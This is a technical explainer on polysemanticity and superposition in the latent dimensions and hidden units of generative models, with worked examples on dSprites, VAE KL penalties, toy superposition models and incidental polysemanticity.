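# Polysemanticity and superposition in the latent units of generative models

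## Latent units and the ways in which one can encode several factors

A generative model produces new examples of some kind of data, such as images, sounds or molecules. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights until its output resembles a collection of real examples. Many generative models work from a short list of numbers called the latent code. Part of the network, the decoder, turns this code into an output such as a picture, and a different code gives a different picture. Each number in the code is a latent dimension. The network also contains hidden units, which are the neurons and channels inside its layers. The word "unit" covers both latent dimensions and hidden units.

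A factor of variation, or factor, is a property of the data that can change by itself, such as the size or position of an object. A latent unit that encodes one factor is monosemantic, and one that encodes several is polysemantic. Researchers often hope that each latent dimension works like a slider labelled with a single factor. If a unit is polysemantic, however, changing it to make an object larger may also move the object or turn it into something else. Anyone who wants to edit one property of an image, or to explain what one part of the network does, then has to work out how the factors came to share the unit.

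### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), the model behind much of the research on latent dimensions. A VAE trains two networks together, an encoder that turns an image into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image, with some noise added in between.

For each image x, the encoder outputs two numbers per latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They describe a normal distribution, the posterior, which covers the code values from which the image could plausibly have come. The model then draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and sets

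z = μ + σε

so that a small σ gives nearly the same z every time and a large σ gives a blurred one. Because the randomness sits in ε alone, training can still adjust μ and σ by following the gradient of the loss. The decoder receives the sampled code and outputs an image, or, for black-and-white images, the probability that each pixel is white.

The loss has two parts:

loss(x) = reconstruction error + Σ KL(j), summed over the latent dimensions j

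The reconstruction error is the negative log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) compares the posterior with a fixed distribution, the prior, which is normally a standard normal in every dimension. Kingma and Welling derive a closed form for it. For one dimension it is

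KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

When μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the KL term is zero. The posterior then equals the prior, so the dimension carries no information. At μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the posterior is narrow and centered far from zero, and the KL term is ½ (4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) ≈ 3.81 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If a dimension lowers the reconstruction error by less than its KL term, training pushes its posterior back to the prior, and the dimension stops carrying information.

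Other generative models have different kinds of latent units. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, which provides the training signal. The coordinates of the random vector are the latent dimensions. The generator's hidden units also matter. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Bau and colleagues that found neurons in GANs that control particular visual characteristics. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. The noise is as large as what the model generates, so there is no small set of latent dimensions to inspect, and it is more natural to study the hidden units of the denoising network.

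### A dataset with known factors

It is easier to test whether a latent dimension encodes a single factor when the factors are known. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a set of computer-drawn images built for this purpose. Each 64 by 64 pixel image shows one white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. The shapes come in 6 scales and 40 orientations, at 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, and every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Size and position are therefore independent in the data, so if a trained model mixes them in one latent dimension, a correlation between them in the data cannot be the reason.

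In an early experiment on these shapes, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) got a fairly good result, reported in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*. They trained a VAE with ten latent dimensions and multiplied the KL term by 4. One dimension came to encode horizontal position, another vertical position and another scale, while two shared rotation. The remaining five matched the prior. When they set the multiplier to zero, the same kind of network produced a dense code that thoroughly mixed the factors.

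None of the five active dimensions was dedicated to shape, and later models have also had trouble separating it. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) reports that shape remained mixed into all the latent dimensions of its models, and suggests that this may be because shape is discrete while latent dimensions are continuous. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) tested FactorVAE, a variant that penalises statistical dependence between latent dimensions. On a score where higher means better separated, FactorVAE reached 0.71 for scale and 0.72 and 0.73 for the two positions, but only 0.24 for shape and 0.05 for rotation.

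### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is an observable property of an individual unit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers usually find such a neuron by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and noticing that they fall into unrelated groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it takes large values for two distinct concepts and intervening on those values changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. The causal condition suits generative models well, since one can change a latent dimension and look at the resulting image.

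Superposition is a property of a whole code or layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for a representation that holds more features than it has dimensions ("features" here are close to what this field calls factors). Each factor has its own direction in the space of codes. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the factors' directions must overlap, and a change in one factor then looks slightly like a change in another.

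Polysemanticity and superposition are often conflated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account, presents superposition as the explanation of polysemantic neurons, but then describes a mismatch between the network's axes and the directions of its features, which can occur without there being more features than neurons. In the main text of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call polysemanticity a consequence of superposition, but they distinguish the two more carefully in an appendix. There they treat polysemanticity as a local property, which one can demonstrate by studying a single neuron, and superposition as a global property, which one can demonstrate only by finding more features than neurons.

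A polysemantic unit therefore does not prove superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a layer may have as many dimensions as features and still represent the features along directions that each involve several neurons. Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights make some features share a neuron, even when there are more neurons than features.

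Superposition forces at least one unit to be polysemantic, but it doesn't determine whether any given unit is. If each of d units responded to at most one factor, the layer could represent at most d factors, so a layer that represents more must have a unit that responds to at least two. The other units can still be monosemantic. For example, a two-dimensional code can represent three factors if brightness lies along dimension 1, while the presence of a heart raises dimension 2 and the presence of a square lowers it. Dimension 1 is then monosemantic, even though the code has more factors than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the small networks they trained. Finding one monosemantic unit is therefore weak evidence that the others are monosemantic.

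### Rotation, superposition, merging and redundancy

The simplest way to examine a latent dimension is to sweep it. Roy and colleagues encode an image, move one dimension from −3 to +3 while holding the others at their encoded values, and decode the result at each step. That range covers 99.7 per cent of values drawn from a standard normal prior. Small codes with known contents show what a sweep looks like when factors are encoded in different ways.

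**Rotation.** Let x and y be the horizontal and vertical position of a shape, measured from the centre of the image, and let the code be

z₁ = 0.71x + 0.71y  z₂ = −0.71x + 0.71y

A shape at x = 1, y = 0 has the code (z₁, z₂) = (0.71, −0.71), where 0.71 stands for 1/√2, and a shape at x = 0, y = 1 has the code (0.71, 0.71). The decoder can recover x as 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂ and y as 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂, but both dimensions are polysemantic. For example, increasing z₁ from −1 to 1 with z₂ at zero raises both x and y from −0.71 to 0.71, so the shape moves along a diagonal. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each dimension encode only one coordinate. A standard normal prior is unchanged by rotation, so the prior alone does not favour the aligned code during training. The form of the encoder's noise may favour it, as the work on training explains.

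**Superposition.** dSprites is a poor illustration here, since every image has a value for every factor. Imagine instead scenes in which a heart, a square and an ellipse may each appear, rarely together, and let a two-dimensional code give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

heart (1, 0)  square (−0.5, 0.87)  ellipse (−0.5, −0.87)

The code of a scene is the sum of the directions of the shapes in it. To read it, the decoder takes the dot product of the code with each direction and sets negative results to zero. A scene with only a square has the code (−0.5, 0.87), which gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the decoder recovers only the square, at full strength. A scene with both a heart and a square has the code (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the decoder recovers both shapes at half strength. When all three shapes are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the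 code of an empty scene. The arrangement therefore works only if the factors seldom occur together.

As dimension 1 increases from −1 to 1, with dimension 2 held at zero, a faint square and a faint ellipse fade and a heart appears. Sweeping dimension 2 changes an ellipse into a square and never produces a heart. Rotating the axes cannot give each shape its own dimension, because two axes cannot line up with three directions.

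**Merging.** A single dimension can also hold several discrete factors as different levels. Let the shape be a square or a heart and its size small or large, and place the four combinations on one line:

| Value of z | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | small square | large square | large heart | small heart |

A single latent unit can encode both shape and size if its values run from small square to large square, large heart and small heart. The decoder can recover both factors exactly, and they may occur in any combination, so unlike superposition, this merging does not depend on the factors being rare. No direction along the unit corresponds to size, because small shapes sit at both ends and large ones in the middle. A sweep shows plateaus with abrupt changes as the square grows, turns into a heart, and then shrinks. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the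 F-Statistic Loss* (2018) illustrates a similar two-factor code, in which a single straight cut recovers one factor but no straight cut recovers the other, although the code holds a full bit of information about it.

The KL formula gives one reason why a VAE might learn such a code. Suppose that the four combinations are equally common and that every level must lie five standard deviations from the point where the decoder would confuse it with its neighbour. The levels are then ±5σ and ±15σ, their mean square is 125σ², and the average penalty is ½ (126σ² − 1 − ln σ²). Its minimum, at σ² = 1/126, is ½ ln 126 ≈ 2.42 nats. With a separate dimension for each factor and the same margin, the levels are ±5σ in both dimensions, and the minimum is 2 × ½ ln 26 ≈ 3.26 nats. Merging the factors therefore gives a lower penalty, and separating them does so only when the margin is below √3 (about 1.7) standard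 deviations. The calculation leaves out the difficulty of learning a decoder with such sharp steps, which may often determine which code the VAE learns.

A redundant code spreads one factor over several dimensions. The standard example is an angle θ encoded as (cos θ, sin θ). Orientations of 10 and 350 degrees get the codes (0.98, 0.17) and (0.98, −0.17), which are close together, just as the images are similar. A single dimension running from 0 to 360 would put them near opposite ends. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) notes that many applications prefer the two-dimensional code for this continuity. Higgins and colleagues found two rotation dimensions in their VAE that appeared to be a sine and a cosine.

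Sweeping either dimension rotates the shape and changes nothing else, so both are monosemantic, but neither gives a full turn. If the decoder uses only the direction of the point, moving the cosine coordinate from −3 to 3 with the sine coordinate fixed at 0.71 rotates the shape from about 167 degrees to about 13. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) also shows single factors encoded in two dimensions, using Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered rooms with six factors. In a representative model with ten latent dimensions, floor colour, wall colour and object colour each took two. This may be because hue is circular, like angle.

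Two terms from *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) distinguish these cases. A code is modular if each latent dimension encodes at most one factor, and compact if each factor is encoded by a single dimension. Only a lack of modularity makes a latent dimension polysemantic. A code with redundant dimensions is modular but not compact, which many researchers accept. A code that merges factors is compact but not modular, and the rotated code above is neither.

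The usual experiments on dSprites use ten latent dimensions for five factors, nominally enough to encode each factor without superposition. But the KL term can make some dimensions inactive, so the number of factors should be compared with the number of active dimensions. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* shows dSprites models that learned only scale and the two positions. The VAE of Higgins and colleagues used five dimensions, two of them for rotation, which left none for shape. A shortage of active dimensions does not establish superposition, since the model could instead have merged factors or dropped one.

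### The choice of factors

Whether a unit is monosemantic or polysemantic depends on which factors are listed. Suppose a code's two dimensions are horizontal and vertical position. Both dimensions are monosemantic if the listed factors are x and y, but polysemantic if the factors are distance and angle from the centre. A shape at (3, 4) is 5 units from the centre at an angle of 53 degrees. Changing the first dimension from 3 to 4 puts it 5.66 units away at 45 degrees, which changes both distance and angle. Similarly, a code made of distance and angle is polysemantic if the factors are x and y, since doubling the distance moves the shape from (3, 4) to (6, 8).

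*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* formally defines disentanglement relative to a list of factors. For example, a code might have one part for colour and another for position, with horizontal and vertical movement mixed together in the position part. This code is disentangled if position is listed as a single factor, but entangled if horizontal and vertical movement are listed separately.

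Some lists of factors may still be better than others. Elhage and colleagues say that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are not, though they find it hard to give a satisfactory definition. One criterion is whether the factors vary independently in the data. On dSprites, this favours x and y over distance and angle. The positions fill a square, so the greatest distances from the centre occur only in the corners, and distance carries information about angle. Higgins and colleagues found that their VAEs very commonly aligned with horizontal and vertical position, although nothing guaranteed it.

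Another of their experiments shows that the obvious list of factors can be wrong. They trained a VAE on images of an "amoeba" with four arms whose lengths were coupled in pairs, so that a single hidden quantity set both lengths in each pair. The network used one latent dimension for each of the two hidden quantities and a third to switch between two halves of one quantity's range. Someone who had listed the four arm lengths as factors would call the dimension for either pair polysemantic, since it changes the lengths of two arms. But if a factor is something that can change by itself, the two lengths in a pair were not separate factors, because they never changed separately in these images.

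Gurnee and colleagues face the same difficulty in deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons might be a single cutlery detector, whereas one that responds to dice and poetry has no comparable explanation. The paper concedes that this distinction is currently subjective. Barez and colleagues add that a concept inside a network may have no human name, so a unit that looks polysemantic could be tracking a single concept that nobody has thought to look for.

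The program that drew the dSprites images supplies a list of their factors, but photographs come without such a list. For a model trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* labels three of the ten latent dimensions "haircut", "bangs" and "baldness". These dimensions are monosemantic if the three labels count as separate factors, but if they count as a single factor, "hair", that factor is spread over three dimensions.

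## What happens when factors outnumber latent dimensions

A model with more factors to represent than latent dimensions can drop some factors, give them overlapping directions, or combine several nonlinearly in one dimension. Which of these it learns depends mainly on how often each factor occurs, how much it contributes to the loss, and what the loss penalises besides errors. Researchers understand this best in a network small enough to solve almost by hand.

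### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained this network to find out when superposition arises. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per factor. Each number is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses x into a code h of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands the code again:

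h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of factor i in the code, b contains a learned constant for each factor, and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighting each factor's error by its importance.

When the network had to represent five factors in two dimensions and every factor was always present, it learned perpendicular directions for the two most important factors and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four factors in two pairs, with the factors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

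The ReLU makes this possible. For a version without it, Elhage and colleagues give the loss as roughly

Σ I(i) (1 − |W(i)|²)² + Σ I(j) (W(i)·W(j))²

where I is importance and the second sum runs over pairs of different factors. The first sum falls as factors gain full-length directions. The second rises with any overlap, positive or negative, and it always outweighs the benefit of an extra factor. With the ReLU, negative overlap does no harm when only one factor is present, because the false readings fall below zero and disappear. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid positive overlap with one another, so the network can store two factors per dimension without error if they appear one at a time. A pentagon exceeds that limit. Its neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so each factor adds 0.31 of its own strength to its neighbours' readings, and the network needs a negative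 b to remove them.

The case of two factors in one dimension shows where dropping gives way to superposition. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a factor is present, and let the second factor have importance I, at most 1, relative to the first. If the network drops the second factor and always outputs its average, the loss is I times the factor's variance:

I (p/3 − p²/4)

If it gives the factors the weights 1 and −1 instead, it makes no error unless both are present. When both are, the code holds only their difference, and the error on each factor equals the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6. The loss is then

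(1 + I) p²/6

Superposing two factors gives a lower loss than dropping the second when p < 4I/(2 + 5I), where p is the probability that each factor is active and I is the second factor's importance relative to the first. The threshold is 0.57 when the factors are equally important and 0.16 when the second is one tenth as important. Superposition does better when factors are rarely active because the loss from dropping a factor is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from superposing it is proportional to p².

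At the threshold, the best weight for the second factor jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change and also found it in trained networks, using ten models for each combination of sparsity and importance. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the same case exactly, without the constant b, and found that some transitions are continuous. McGrath also found a solution that the original analysis had missed, which occurs when both factors are common and important. In this solution, both factors get nearly the same weight and the network cannot distinguish them.

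Larger versions behave similarly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) repeated the experiment and found 16 or 17 factors represented in 5 dimensions, and 41 to 46 factors in 20 dimensions. In the five-dimensional code, the average absolute cosine between two factors' directions was 0.33. A network can also superpose some factors and drop others. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls a representation partial if it holds more factors than dimensions but leaves some out, and full if it holds them all.

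Elhage and colleagues adapt a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to bound the number of factors that m latent dimensions can represent. This number can grow at most in proportion to m/(−p ln p), where p is the probability that a factor is active. Reducing p from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the limit by a factor of about 3.3.

Superposition can occur in hidden units that perform computation as well as in codes that only store information. In another experiment from the same paper, a network with 40 hidden neurons learned to output the absolute values of 100 factors. When p was 0.3 or more, each neuron responded to a single factor. A few neurons were slightly polysemantic at p = 0.1, and all 40 were highly polysemantic at p = 0.001.

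### Removing one dimension from a superposed code

The earlier code for a heart, a square and an ellipse, with directions 120 degrees apart, is a small instance of the toy model with b = 0. The table gives the readings for heart, square and ellipse after the ReLU, first for the intact code and then with one dimension set to zero.

| Scene | Intact code | Dimension 1 set to zero | Dimension 2 set to zero |
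|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Square | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Ellipse | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Heart and square | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Heart and ellipse | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Square and ellipse | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

Without dimension 1, the heart disappears from every scene, so a heart with a square becomes identical to a square alone, and a heart alone becomes identical to an empty scene. The square and the ellipse remain distinct, at three quarters of their strength. Without dimension 2, the heart remains, but the square and the ellipse become indistinguishable because each produces the same faint mixture of both.

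Testing only scenes with a single shape can misleadingly suggest that dimension 1 encodes the heart, because removing it deletes the heart and only dims the other shapes. As the last row shows, removing dimension 1 also deletes a square and an ellipse that appear together, because the parts of their directions that lie along dimension 2 cancel. In the scene with a heart and a square, removing dimension 1 raises the square's reading from 0.5 to 0.75, because the heart had been interfering with it through that dimension.

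### The mean and spread of a VAE's latent dimensions

The toy model has no noise in its code and no KL term, and each of its factors has a natural zero. In dSprites every factor is always present, which corresponds to p = 1 in the toy model. At that setting, the toy model drops the least important factors. A VAE doesn't have to drop them, because its encoder and decoder are nonlinear. Its KL term also penalizes precision, and a short derivation gives the size of the penalty.

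Take one latent dimension of a trained VAE and replace z by az + b, where a and b are now any two constants. If the last layer of the encoder makes this change and the first layer of the decoder undoes it, every reconstruction stays the same. Only the KL term changes. Its average over the data, written E, becomes

½ (E[(aμ + b)²] + a²E[σ²] − 1 − E[ln σ²] − ln a²)

At a minimum of the loss, no small change in a or b can reduce this expression, so both of its derivatives must be zero at a = 1 and b = 0. The derivative with respect to b gives E[μ] = 0, and the derivative with respect to a gives

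E[μ²] + E[σ²] = 1

Since z = μ + σε, the left-hand side is the mean square of z over the whole dataset. Each latent dimension of an ideally trained VAE therefore has zero mean and unit second moment. Kalinin (2026) derives the condition this way in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*. The condition holds for any weight on the KL term, because the weight multiplies the whole expression.

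With the second moment fixed at 1, the average KL term for a dimension reduces to −E[ln σ]. Each halving of σ adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit, to this term. The earlier code that merged shape and size in four levels also has a second moment of 1, since its penalty was lowest at 126σ² = 1.

The argument assumes that the decoder can undo the change of scale without increasing the loss and that training has converged, and neither is certain in practice. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, trained VAEs with ten latent dimensions on dSprites and measured the variance of μ, which is below 1 when the condition holds. The variance averaged about 1.40 across the five strongly active dimensions of the ordinary VAE, and 1.05 across the five active dimensions of a model with the KL term multiplied by 4. Kalinin points out that convergence is slow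 because the pull towards the condition is proportional to the KL weight. That would fit the difference between Shi's two models, although they also started from different random seeds.

### Suppression, mixing and folding

Kalinin distinguishes three outcomes when a VAE has too few latent dimensions. The model can suppress a factor, leaving no information about it in the code; mix it with other factors; or encode it in a dimension that already represents something else.

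A folded code stores two factors in one latent dimension. As the dimension's value increases, one factor moves back and forth through its range, while the other changes from one pass to the next. For example, a dimension might encode a shape's horizontal position and size. Over the first third of the dimension's range, a small shape moves from left to right; over the second third, a medium shape moves from right to left; and over the last third, a large shape moves from left to right. The decoder can recover both factors from this one value. But if the codes fill the range evenly, the dimension has a correlation of 0.94 with size and only 0.11 with position, so a test based on correlation would classify it as a size unit.

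The number of passes, N, depends on a trade-off. Let A be the strength of the added factor, meaning the variance it causes in the images divided by twice the product of the KL weight and the decoder's noise variance. Kalinin's approximation of the loss is

A/N² + ln N + constant

More passes divide the range of the added factor more finely, so the squared error on it falls as 1/N². But each pass has only 1/N of the dimension's length, so σ must be N times smaller to keep the other factor equally precise, which adds ln N to the KL term. The best number of passes is about √(2A). Kalinin's direct optimisation gave 3, 4 and 6 passes for A = 4, 8 and 16. A single pass effectively drops the added factor, and given this trade-off, two passes are better only when A exceeds about 0.92. Multiplying the KL weight by four divides A by four, which would reduce six passes to three and suppress a weaker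 factor altogether. In the extreme case, the whole code becomes uninformative. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, found that this happens once the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction.

Ordinary training rarely finds the folded solution. When Kalinin trained two-dimensional VAEs on data with three independent factors, the networks usually suppressed the third factor or mixed it with the other two. Kalinin suggests that training may stop in one of several competing minima, but does not show this. The evidence that trained networks fold factors is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they suppress or mix them.

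One of Kalinin's trained models, a VAE with two latent dimensions, encodes rotated images of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 3 and 8. Each digit forms a ring in the latent plane, and the rings lie inside one another, with radii from 0.40 for the zeros to 2.24 for the ones. A point's distance from the centre indicates the digit, and its angle indicates the digit's orientation. Varying either dimension generally changes both the digit and its orientation, so each dimension is polysemantic even though the plane as a whole is quite orderly.

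Kalinin also gives a minimum of m + s − 1 dimensions for keeping factors separate when m continuous factors vary where s discrete classes meet. dSprites has three shapes and four other factors: size, orientation and two position coordinates. If those four are treated as continuous, the code would need at least six dimensions, or seven if orientation is encoded as both a sine and a cosine. The VAE of Higgins and colleagues had a ten-dimensional code but used only five dimensions, none of them for shape, so it falls short of this minimum.

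Adding latent dimensions may not stop factors from sharing them. In a calculation with three classes and one continuous factor, Kalinin found a lower loss when the class shared the factor's dimension than when a three-dimensional code kept the two apart. Using a new dimension adds to the KL term, and reusing an occupied one can raise the loss by less.

Rare classes show how far this differs from the toy model. Let χ be the squared difference between the typical images of two classes, divided by the same quantity as in the definition of A. Kalinin calculated two thresholds for χ, given the share of the data that a class makes up. Above the lower threshold, a code that separates the classes has a lower loss than one that mixes them. Above the higher threshold, the mixing code also becomes unstable under small changes.

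| Share of the data | Separation lowers the loss above χ = | Mixed code becomes unstable above χ = |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.28 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 3.97 | 5.6 |
| 3% | 5.94 | 17.2 |
| 1% | 7.46 | 50.5 |

Between the two values, training can remain in a mixed code even though a better one exists. This range is very wide for a class with 1 per cent of the data. Rarity makes a class harder to represent here because precision adds to the KL term on every image but helps only on the rare ones. In the toy model, by contrast, rarity makes it easier to store another factor. An extra dimension can help training leave the mixed code. In a calculation with three classes, a rare class with 2 per cent of the data stayed mixed with the others in one dimension but separated spontaneously in two.

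### Merging discrete factors

In dSprites, shape takes only 3 values and size only 6, and Shi found that a single latent dimension encoded both. The dimension correlated with both factors, and its histogram over the dataset had many local peaks, which Shi attributes to the 18 combinations of shape and size. The histogram's overall outline still resembled the normal prior. Shi had added a term to the loss that rewards latent dimensions for high entropy, and a merged factor has higher entropy than either factor alone. That term cannot fully explain the merging, because a similar but less distinct pattern appeared in the model without it.

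This evidence is only suggestive. Shi trained each model from ten random seeds but reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error for each family of models, so it is unclear how often merging occurs. The paper also relies on correlations and histograms and does not vary the dimension's value to see how the decoder's output changes. The evidence is even weaker for the related claim that continuous factors spread over several dimensions. Shi's example is vertical position in two dimensions, but an earlier passage places each of those dimensions in a different, separately trained model.

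Merging factors into one dimension requires a precise code. Eighteen equally common combinations hold ln 18 ≈ 2.89 nats (4.17 bits) of information. A dimension's average KL term is at least the information it carries, and under the unit second moment condition it equals −E[ln σ]. A dimension that stores all 18 combinations without error must therefore have −E[ln σ] ≥ ln 18, which means a typical σ of at most 1/18 ≈ 0.056. If the measured σ were clearly higher, the decoder could not be recovering every combination.

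Practical codes need a smaller σ, because evenly spaced levels use the normal prior inefficiently. With a margin of five standard deviations, as in the earlier four-level example, σ falls to 0.019 and the KL term rises to 3.95 nats. Storing shape and size in separate dimensions with the same margin gives a KL term of 2.11 + 2.84 = 4.95 nats, so merging them saves 1 nat per image. The two arrangements again have equal KL terms at a margin of √3 standard deviations, and this value is the same for any two numbers of levels. At that margin the decoder would misread about 8 per cent of codes from levels in the middle of the range, so merging has the lower KL term whenever reconstruction requires greater accuracy than this.

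Merging factors has this benefit no matter how many dimensions are free. In Shi's model with the KL term multiplied by 4, only five of the ten dimensions were active, so the model could have used one of the other five for shape. Merging is therefore poor evidence that a code has run out of dimensions.

Merging is also not a form of superposition under the stricter recent definitions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) requires the code to be a linear function of more factors than it has dimensions, and no linear function can arrange 18 combinations of two factors on a line in an arbitrary order. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines superposition as encoding more features than can be represented without interference, whereas a merged code can be free of error. The difference matters in practice because methods that search for overlapping directions,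 such as sparse autoencoders, assume a structure that a merged dimension lacks.

### Whether a Gaussian prior forces superposition

Elhage and colleagues see no reason why superposition should not also occur in the latent spaces of generative models, and suggest that it may be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult. In a footnote, they conjecture that the latent spaces of some models "may in fact force models to use superposition". VAEs and GANs usually assume that codes have a Gaussian distribution. A sparse factor is far from Gaussian because it is zero most of the time, but a sum of many independent sparse factors looks increasingly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem.

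Excess kurtosis gives a rough idea of how many factors must share a dimension before their sum looks Gaussian. It is the mean fourth power of a zero-mean variable divided by its squared variance, minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian. Suppose a factor is absent 95 per cent of the time and otherwise has a standard normal size. Its variance is 0.05 and its mean fourth power is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so its excess kurtosis is 0.15/0.0025 − 3 = 57. Adding N independent factors with this distribution divides the excess kurtosis by N. It therefore takes 114 factors in the same dimension to reduce it to 0.5, and their sum is still visibly heavier-tailed than a Gaussian.

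A code could reach that number without superposition by rotating 114 factors in 114 dimensions so that each dimension contains a little of every factor. Every dimension would be polysemantic and nearly Gaussian. But because the prior is the same in every direction, rotation doesn't bring the code's joint distribution any closer to the prior. To bring it closer, the model would have to encode more factors than there are dimensions. So if the prior does exert this kind of pressure, the pressure is towards superposition.

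However, the KL term does not require a Gaussian code. Its average over the dataset is the information the code carries about the image plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Only this divergence penalizes a non-Gaussian shape, and the penalty is finite, so a better reconstruction can outweigh it. The condition derived above fixes only the mean and second moment, so a code made of separate clusters can also satisfy it, as Kalinin notes.

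To illustrate the size of the penalty, suppose one dimension is reserved for a rare factor, a shape present in 5 per cent of images. When the shape is absent, the posterior has mean −0.17 and standard deviation 0.7, and when it is present, mean 3.18 and standard deviation 0.1. The second moment over all images is 1, and the two posteriors hardly overlap. The average KL term is −(0.95 ln 0.7 + 0.05 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.45 nats. About 0.20 of this is information about whether the shape is present, and the remaining 0.26 or so comes from the mismatch with the prior. Over hundreds of rare factors, a mismatch of a quarter of a nat each could create a real incentive to share dimensions, but it does not make sharing necessary.

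GANs are a sharper test of the word "force" because their codes are Gaussian by construction. A generator can still reserve one latent dimension for a rare object by rendering the object only when that dimension exceeds 1.645, which happens 5 per cent of the time. The conjecture thus assumes that the model represents factors linearly, so that a sparse factor produces a sparse code. A nonlinear generator or decoder can use a threshold to represent a sparse factor with a code that isn't sparse.

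No published experiment appears to test the conjecture directly. One could test it by training VAEs on the same sparse factors, some with a Gaussian prior and others with a sparse prior, and comparing how many factors each code represents in overlapping directions.

### Polysemanticity by chance

Units can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them to represent each factor separately. The result by Lecomte and colleagues mentioned earlier comes from *Incidental polysemanticity*, which studies a variant of the toy model with at least as many hidden neurons as factors. Each input contains a single factor, and the loss penalizes the sum of the absolute activations.

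Before training, each factor has small random weights to all the neurons. Minimizing the reconstruction error increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all of them at the same rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until a single neuron represents the factor, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start. Two factors may have their largest initial weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the factors interfere and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. The output ReLU prevents this interference when the signs are opposite, so the neuron continues to represent both factors and remains polysemantic.

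For n factors and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of factors. The two factors in a pair start on the same neuron with probability 1/m and have opposite signs half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). With 100 factors, that is roughly 25 for 100 neurons and 2.5 for 1,000, and it falls well below one only at around 10,000 neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports experiments that agreed with this estimate. If a network had just enough neurons to avoid superposition, about a quarter of them could still be polysemantic.

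The result depends on how the data is designed. A reader of the report objected that two factors can share a neuron without any drawback only because they never occur together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did. The researchers replied that most unrelated factors very rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect needed measuring. The objection is especially strong for dSprites, where the factors always occur together.

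Another special feature is the penalty on activations. The researchers explain that without it the network would have no preferred axes, and it would make little sense to ask what an individual neuron encodes. A standard VAE has no such penalty, so the n²/4m estimate does not carry over to its latent dimensions. Random starting weights still matter in a VAE. Shi reports markedly different encoding patterns from different seeds, and Kalinin's calculations contain several competing minima. Repeated training could help separate the explanations. A mixture that arises by chance should change from seed to seed, but one that lowers the loss, as merging shape and size can, should recur.

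## Scoring how many factors a unit responds to

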